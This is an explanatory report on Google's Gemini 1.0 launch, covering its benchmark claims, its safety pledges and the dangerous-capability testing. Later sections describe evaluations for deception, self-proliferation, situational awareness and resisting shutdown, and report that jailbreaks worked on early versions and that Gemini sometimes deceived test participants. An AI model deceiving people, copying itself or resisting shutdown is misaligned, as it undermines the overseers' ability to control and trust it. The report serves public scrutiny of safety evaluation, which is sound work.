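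The anonymous sources were mostly right. Google launched Gemini online on 6 December but did not release its largest model until February 2024. The new version of Bard worked only in English at first, which fits the reported trouble with other languages.

### What Google delivered in December

Pichai and Hassabis (2023) announced three sizes of Gemini in *Introducing Gemini*. Google switched Bard to a version of Pro, the middle size, on launch day and gave developers access to Pro a week later. Nano, the smallest, ran on Google's Pixel 8 Pro phone. Ultra, the largest, was meant to compete with GPT-4.

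Google met its goal of offering Gemini in several sizes, which was the easiest one to verify. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.0 describes two versions of Nano, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. Google made them by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. It stored each parameter in four bits, so the bigger version needs about 1.6 gigabytes, little enough for a phone.

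But people could not use the best model. Peers, a columnist at The Information, complained that Pro was comparable to what OpenAI had released a year earlier. Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* likewise treated Pro as a competitor to GPT-3.5, the older model behind the original ChatGPT.

Google also met the goal of native multimodality for input. It trained the models jointly on text, images, audio and video, whereas other developers had been "stitching" separate parts together, as Hassabis put it. Gemini still involved a little stitching, since it received audio as features from the separately developed Universal Speech Model and handled video as a series of still frames.

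On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, Ultra scored 59.4% with one attempt per question, against 56.8% for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. This result is good evidence that joint training can produce a strong model, but it only weakly supports the claim that joint training caused Ultra's lead, because the two models differed in many other ways and OpenAI had not published GPT-4V's design.

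Google's most popular demonstration was a video in which Gemini appeared to chat with someone about drawings and objects moving in front of a camera. Popular Science's *Google announces Gemini, its ‘multimodal’ answer to ChatGPT* noted that Google had edited the video. Google then acknowledged that it had given the model still frames and written prompts, so the spoken conversation never took place.

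Image generation was only partly ready at launch. The technical report includes an example in which Ultra is asked what to make from pink and green yarn and generates suggestions for an avocado and a bunny, with a picture of each, but no Gemini product could do this yet. When Bard began making images in February 2024, it used a separate model, Imagen 2. Google did not announce native image output for a Gemini product until Gemini 2.0 in December 2024. In the group conversation published by The Transcript Desk, Kavukcuoglu has since described the original Gemini as "mostly focused on understanding and text output".

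From 13 December, developers could connect Pro to their own software, which let it use tools, but Google published little evidence that Gemini was unusually efficient at this. The technical report's main example of a larger system was AlphaCode 2, a program for coding competitions. It used specially trained versions of Pro to write a huge number of candidate programs, then filtered, grouped and ranked them. It solved 43% of 77 competition problems, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode, and Google estimated that it did better than 85% of human entrants.

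AlphaCode 2 was also the closest thing to AlphaGo at the launch. Like AlphaGo, it searched through many possibilities and used a model to judge them, but it compared finished programs instead of looking ahead move by move, and it was not part of Bard. A few months later, Hassabis told Patel that AlphaGo-style planning was "kind of missing from our current large models". His June claim was premature, at least for the Gemini that people could use.

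AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, came much closer. It combined a language model with the learning method of AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, and worked on mathematical proofs, which a computer can check. Later Gemini models also used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning they do before answering.

Google was inconsistent about planning. In the launch post, Pichai and Hassabis listed it among the improvements Bard was getting that day, but also listed advances in planning and memory as aims for future versions. When Platformer asked about agents that could make reservations, Hassabis said his team was "pushing hard on that" and Pichai called them "innovations to come". By May 2026, Hassabis was saying that agents were "starting to work", according to Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*.

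Gemini 1.0's memory was limited to its context window of 32,768 tokens. In a test that placed a piece of information at the beginning of the window and filled the rest with other text, Ultra retrieved the information 98% of the time. Gemini 1.5 extended the window to up to a million tokens in February 2024.

### The launch scores

Google's headline result was that Ultra beat the best previous score on 30 of 32 benchmarks. The two exceptions appear to be WikiLingua, a summarization test on which PaLM 2 did better, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense on which GPT-4 scored 95.3% and Ultra 87.8%.

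A little extra training can change such scores. On HellaSwag, Google found that a hundred extra training steps on web pages related to the test's training questions raised Ultra's score to 96.0%, under slightly different test conditions. The count of 30 also seems to leave out some specialist models, since PaLI-X, an older Google model fine-tuned for two of the image tests, had scored higher than Ultra on both. Many of Ultra's wins over GPT-4 were narrow, such as 53.2% against 52.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

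Ultra's most famous score was 90.04% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Google presented Ultra as the first model to beat human experts on the test, whose creators had estimated the experts' score at 89.8%. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so a score near 90% has a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point, roughly the size of Ultra's lead over the experts.

The comparison with GPT-4 depended on how Google asked the questions. The usual method shows the model five sample questions with answers and then takes its direct answer to a new one. Google used a more elaborate method, uncertainty-routed chain of thought, in which the model reasons through each question 32 times. If enough of the attempts agree, their answer counts. Otherwise, the software discards them all and takes the model's most likely answer without written reasoning. Google used a separate set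 of questions to choose the required level of agreement for each model.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five sample questions, direct answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Majority vote of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Uncertainty-routed, 32 reasoned answers | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 scored higher with the first two methods. Google acknowledged in the technical report's appendix that Ultra benefited more from the routing than GPT-4 did. The five-point gain means that when Ultra's reasoned answers differed, its direct answer was right much more often than the majority answer.

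The chart in the launch post compared Ultra's 90.0% from the new method with GPT-4's 86.4% from the usual one. A developer is entitled to find the best way of using its own model, and Google did apply the new method to GPT-4 as well, but the chart made Ultra's lead look like nearly four points when it was under three with both models using the new method. The chart also concealed that Ultra scored lower than GPT-4 when both used the usual method.

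Gemini Pro, the model Bard users got, scored 79.1% on MMLU when it made eight reasoned attempts at each question. It scored 71.8% by the usual method, which was less than two points above GPT-3.5's score.

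## What Google said about Gemini's safety before launch

Google was much less exact about Gemini's safety than about its exam scores, which it reported to a tenth of a percentage point. Before the launch, its leaders made a few short promises about Gemini and gave broader warnings about AI in general. The warnings attracted the most attention but didn't commit Google to anything. Google also signed agreements that covered some models and not others.

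### The promises about Gemini

In their merger note of April 2023, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that the new unit would ensure the "bold and responsible development of general AI". Hassabis used the same two adjectives in his own note and also called for "greater speed". Neither note gave staff guidance on what to do when boldness and responsibility conflicted.

Pichai was slightly more specific at I/O on 10 May. According to the keynote text that Google published, Gemini would become available once "fine-tuned and rigorously tested for safety", which put testing before release. But Pichai did not name the tests or identify anyone who could stop a release. He also did not say what result would count as a failure, so almost any serious round of testing would keep the promise.

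He also promised that every image Google's AI generated would carry metadata identifying it, and he said Google was building watermarking into its models. When Bard began generating images in February 2024, Google embedded its SynthID watermark in them.

The Responsibility and Safety Council was the main reviewer inside the merged unit. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* lists Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president, as its chairs. The council set targets for some of Gemini's tests, including those on child safety, and a separate Google team reviewed the products built on the model. Google did not say whether either group could veto a launch, an obvious question after the dispute over Bard's shortened review.

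### The warnings about AI in general

Hassabis had been urging caution since before the merger. In January 2023 he told TIME that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things" and compared some AI developers to experimenters who do not realise they are holding dangerous material.

On 1 May, the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, had left Google after a decade there. He wanted to talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. He told the Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until Microsoft's new Bing threatened its search business, and that the resulting race might be impossible to stop. He consoled himself about his own part in it with what he called the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." The same day he wrote on Twitter that Google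 had "acted very responsibly". His complaint was about the race, so his departure is poor evidence about Gemini in particular.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis, Shane Legg, Ibrahim and James Manyika signed it, as did Hinton and OpenAI's Sam Altman, but Pichai did not. The statement contains no specific demands, which helps explain how the heads of competing laboratories could all sign it.

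Hassabis explained his position more fully to WIRED in June, in the interview where he compared Gemini to AlphaGo. He said AI's potential benefits for health and climate science made it imperative to keep developing it. He also said that nobody knew for certain that AI would become a major danger, but that at the current pace there was not much time to develop safeguards. He cited Gemini as a reason to think the pace would continue, saying "we have no reason to believe" that the things his team was building into it "won't work". In October he told the Guardian that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change.

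Hassabis said he was building the next model despite these dangers because the benefits were too large to give up. Many people at the leading laboratories would add that less careful developers would carry on anyway. Outsiders can check whether a developer looks for the dangers it has warned about and is prepared to delay a model that has them, though not how sincerely anyone holds these views. Google DeepMind's own researchers had just described how a developer could do both.

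### The proposal for testing extreme risks

Two weeks after I/O, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test their models for the ability to do harm on a very large scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ten of the 21 researchers who wrote it worked at Google DeepMind, and the others included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities.

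"Model evaluation for extreme risks" described two kinds of evaluation that a developer needs. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could do serious harm if someone, or the model itself, tried to use it that way. The capabilities include cyberattacks, deception, help with weapons, long-range planning and self-proliferation, which means copying itself and acquiring the money and computers to keep running. An alignment evaluation measures whether the model tends to use its abilities harmfully, for instance by pursuing goals nobody gave it or resisting shutdown, and whether it resists users who want it to misbehave.

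A model can have a dangerous capability without being inclined to use it. For example, it might be able to write working attack software but reliably refuse to. Shevlane and colleagues suggested treating such a model as highly dangerous anyway, because the refusals might fail. The developer would then need very strong controls against misuse and very good evidence of alignment before releasing it.

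Under the proposal, the developer tests smaller or earlier models before the large training run, forecasts what the large model will be able to do, and repeats the tests at intervals during training. If the results are worrying, the developer should delay or pause the run while researchers find the cause. They might then change the training data or method, or train a smaller model instead. Before release, outside researchers and independent auditors also test the model, and the developer then widens access in stages.

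In a footnote, the researchers advised developers against making firm promises to customers or investors about release dates. Google had put itself under this kind of pressure by giving some cloud customers a November date for Gemini, but it still postponed the launch.

Shevlane (2023) acknowledged in *An early warning system for novel AI risks* that some risks would go undetected because they depend on social and economic forces outside the model. The larger gap was that the paper was a research proposal. It set no numerical limits and did not bind Google, even though Gemini, the model it most obviously applied to, was already in training.

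### What Google agreed to

Google accepted more definite obligations on July 21, when it joined Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in making voluntary commitments, as ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) reported. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the terms.

For each major public release within scope, a company had to arrange red-teaming by its own staff and independent experts. Testers had to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication, and bias. The company also had to publish a report on the model's limitations, safety evaluations and adversarial test results, but it could leave out dangerous-capability results that would be irresponsible to disclose. The companies agreed only to "work toward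 information sharing" with governments, not to hand over test results.

The commitments that mention particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful" than any already released, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Gemini Ultra qualified according to Google's reported benchmark scores, but Gemini Pro almost certainly did not, because it was closer to GPT-3.5. The most specific safety agreement Google had signed therefore probably didn't cover the model it put into Bard on launch day, which was the one the public could use. Limiting the agreement to the strongest models is still defensible, since new dangers are most likely in them.

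On 26 July, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to support safety research, share good practice and communicate with governments. It later set up a fund of more than $10 million, mainly for independent research on testing. Members had to show a strong commitment to safety, but the Forum did not approve or reject models.

Britain's technology secretary then asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Google DeepMind and five others published theirs on 27 October, according to CADE's *Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, among top AI firms sharing safety policies*. A machine-written summary in AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Google DeepMind)* (2023) mentions oversight by a council, evaluations, red-teaming and information sharing.

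The summit produced an agreement on government testing. Google and Google DeepMind both took part in the session on 2 November (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023), 34 days before Google launched Gemini. Countries and companies would "collaborate on testing the next generation of AI models" for national security, safety and societal risks, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The UK government described this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging whether their models were safe. But the agreement was voluntary and gave no government the power to block a release. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in a statement released by the UK government (2023) that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

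### What Google disclosed on launch day

Pichai and Hassabis wrote in the launch post that Gemini had "the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google AI model to date". That may well be true, but it compares Gemini only with Google's earlier models. They also said that Google had done research into cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomy, and that outside experts were stress-testing the models. They gave no results from this work and promised more details soon.

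The technical report that Google published the same day had about four pages on safety, mostly describing its process. Google's staff had listed about 20 types of harm, such as hate speech and dangerous advice, and written or generated questions likely to provoke each one. They then had a language model revise its own answers to fit Google's content policies, and trained Gemini on the improved answers. Google reported that this had dealt with a majority of the text problems it found in Pro, without making the model noticeably less helpful, but did not say how large the majority was.

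Google reported that extra training cut the share of Pro's answers containing errors from 7.9% to 3.4% on one set of factual questions. On questions with no good answer, such as those based on a false premise, the training raised the rate at which Pro correctly declined to answer from zero to 69%. Google thus disclosed some substantial remaining weaknesses, but its report had no results for dangerous capabilities, even though it had said it was testing for them.

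### The extra checks on Ultra

Google held Ultra back because, Pichai and Hassabis said, it was still going through "extensive trust and safety checks", including red-teaming by outside parties. Selected customers, developers and safety experts would try it first. Google released Ultra to paying subscribers on 8 February 2024, about nine weeks after the launch. In *Bard becomes Gemini*, the company said it had completed the checks and pointed readers to an updated technical report.

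Safety may not have been the only reason for the wait. The Information's sources had blamed Gemini's earlier delay on trouble with non-English questions, and Google was still improving Ultra's general quality. Even so, Google widened access in stages, as Shevlane and colleagues had recommended, while under heavy pressure to show that it could match GPT-4.

The updated technical report was much more informative. Simple jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, had caused early versions of the model to produce answers promoting violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. Google fixed this in later versions. It also found that safety training on text alone did not work when a harmful question came with a picture, so it built separate training data for those cases.

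One example compared Gemini Pro with an older version of Bard. When a tester asked for a credible-looking web page saying that the Earth is flat, the older Bard wrote the page and praised its use of scientific terms. Gemini declined, then suggested how to label such a page if it was meant as satire.

Google acknowledged that Gemini's text responses still needed improvement, particularly on harassment and medical advice. Red-teamers found faults in Ultra across Google's content policies without trying very hard, and found more when they tried harder. Google said it was still working on these faults but did not publish how often the attacks succeeded.

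For the product built on Ultra, 164 Google employees in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations. Suppose some fault appears at random in one conversation out of 1,000. The chance of missing it completely in 1,400 conversations is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,400 ≈ 0.25

so the testers would have about a one in four chance of never seeing it. A service with a million conversations a day would produce the fault about 1,000 times daily. Skilled testers do better than this because they aim at likely faults. Google also let tens of thousands of its staff use the product, and they sent 100,000 queries in the first 14 hours. That makes a one-in-1,000 fault almost certain to appear, although someone still has to notice and report it.

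The outside groups tested a December 2023 version of Ultra for "a number of weeks". They had less than ten weeks before the public release, even if they started on December 1. They designed their own tests and wrote their reports independently of Google. But they could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, with at least some of the safety filters on. Google wanted them to see what an ordinary user would see. This is a reasonable way to test a product, but testers learn less about what the underlying model could do if someone got past the filters.

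On 22 February, two weeks after Ultra's release, Google stopped Gemini's image generator from making pictures of people after it drew people of various races as Nazi-era German soldiers. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The pictures came from Imagen 2, so they do not reflect on the tests of Ultra itself, but they suggest that Google's product reviews could still miss a fault that users found within days.

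### The dangerous-capability results

The updated technical report also contained Google's first published results on the dangers that its leaders had been warning about.

| Area | What Google tested | What Google found |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Hacking challenges, and spotting weaknesses in code | Solved some entry-level challenges, struggled with longer ones, and rarely spotted weaknesses accurately |
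| Persuasion and deception | One-to-one conversations with human participants | Sometimes deceived or influenced people, with mixed results overall |
| Self-proliferation | Tasks relevant to gaining resources and improving itself | Not close to succeeding at most of them |
| Situational awareness | Noticing chances to alter the computer system it was running on | Generally failed without hints |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Expert-marked answers to adversarial questions, and multiple-choice tests | Unlikely to give information leading to catastrophic harm |

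On 20 March 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published more detail in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which covers every area in the table except the last. They found no strong dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.0 but reported some early warning signs.

A failure rate doesn't show how close a model came to completing a task. Phuong and colleagues therefore also measured how much help the model needed from a human expert, in bits. If the model proposes 16 possible next actions and the expert picks the right one, the expert has supplied log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A task that needs five such choices requires 20 bits of help, and a model choosing at random among its own proposals would succeed about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). A successor that needs only 5 bits would succeed about once in 32 attempts, though both models might score zero in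 a handful of trials. The researchers also asked professional forecasters when future models would pass the tests.

This was serious work, and few companies had published anything comparable, but it appeared more than three months after Pro reached the public and six weeks after Ultra did. Google had run at least some of the tests earlier, so the late publication does not show that it released the models untested. However, nobody outside the company could examine the evidence before Google decided to release them.

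The results also mostly covered one half of what Shevlane and colleagues had proposed. Google tested what Gemini could do, and its red-teamers tested whether users could talk it into misbehaving. Google published no comparable tests of whether the model would pursue goals of its own or resist being shut down. That omission probably mattered little because Gemini was so weak at long tasks. A model that cannot carry out a plan is not very dangerous whatever it is inclined to do, but this argument gets weaker with each generation of models.

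Google first published thresholds in May 2024, in its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defined "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra protections, and set out how often to test for them. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* quoted the company as saying that these risks were "beyond the reach of present-day models". The framework provided roughly the detail that Pichai's I/O promise had lacked, but came a year after that promise and about five months after Gemini 1.0 launched.

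Google did not name the outside groups that tested Ultra or publish their full reports. It has not released the rates at which Gemini 1.0 broke its content policies, the targets that the Responsibility and Safety Council set, or the scores behind its reassurance about weapons. There are good reasons to keep some details of weapons tests private, but it is less clear why the rate of harassing replies should be secret.

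Google was slower to report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later and much stronger model. It made the model available on 25 March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish the first model card for it, a short document summarising its tests and limitations. TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians accused Google that August of breaking a safety pledge it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

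### What governments received

When Google launched Gemini, the Guardian reported that the company would share the results of Ultra's red-teaming with the US government, in line with an executive order that President Biden had signed on 30 October. The order required companies to report safety tests of very powerful models, with an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Epoch AI has estimated that Ultra took about half that. If the estimate is right, the order probably did not require Google to share the results. Neither Google nor the US government appears to have published what Google shared. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

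Britain had set up an AI Safety Institute to carry out the testing agreed at Bletchley Park. In April 2024, Politico reported that most leading companies had still not let the institute test their models before release. Two people briefed on the matter said that Google DeepMind was the only one that had allowed anything close to such testing.
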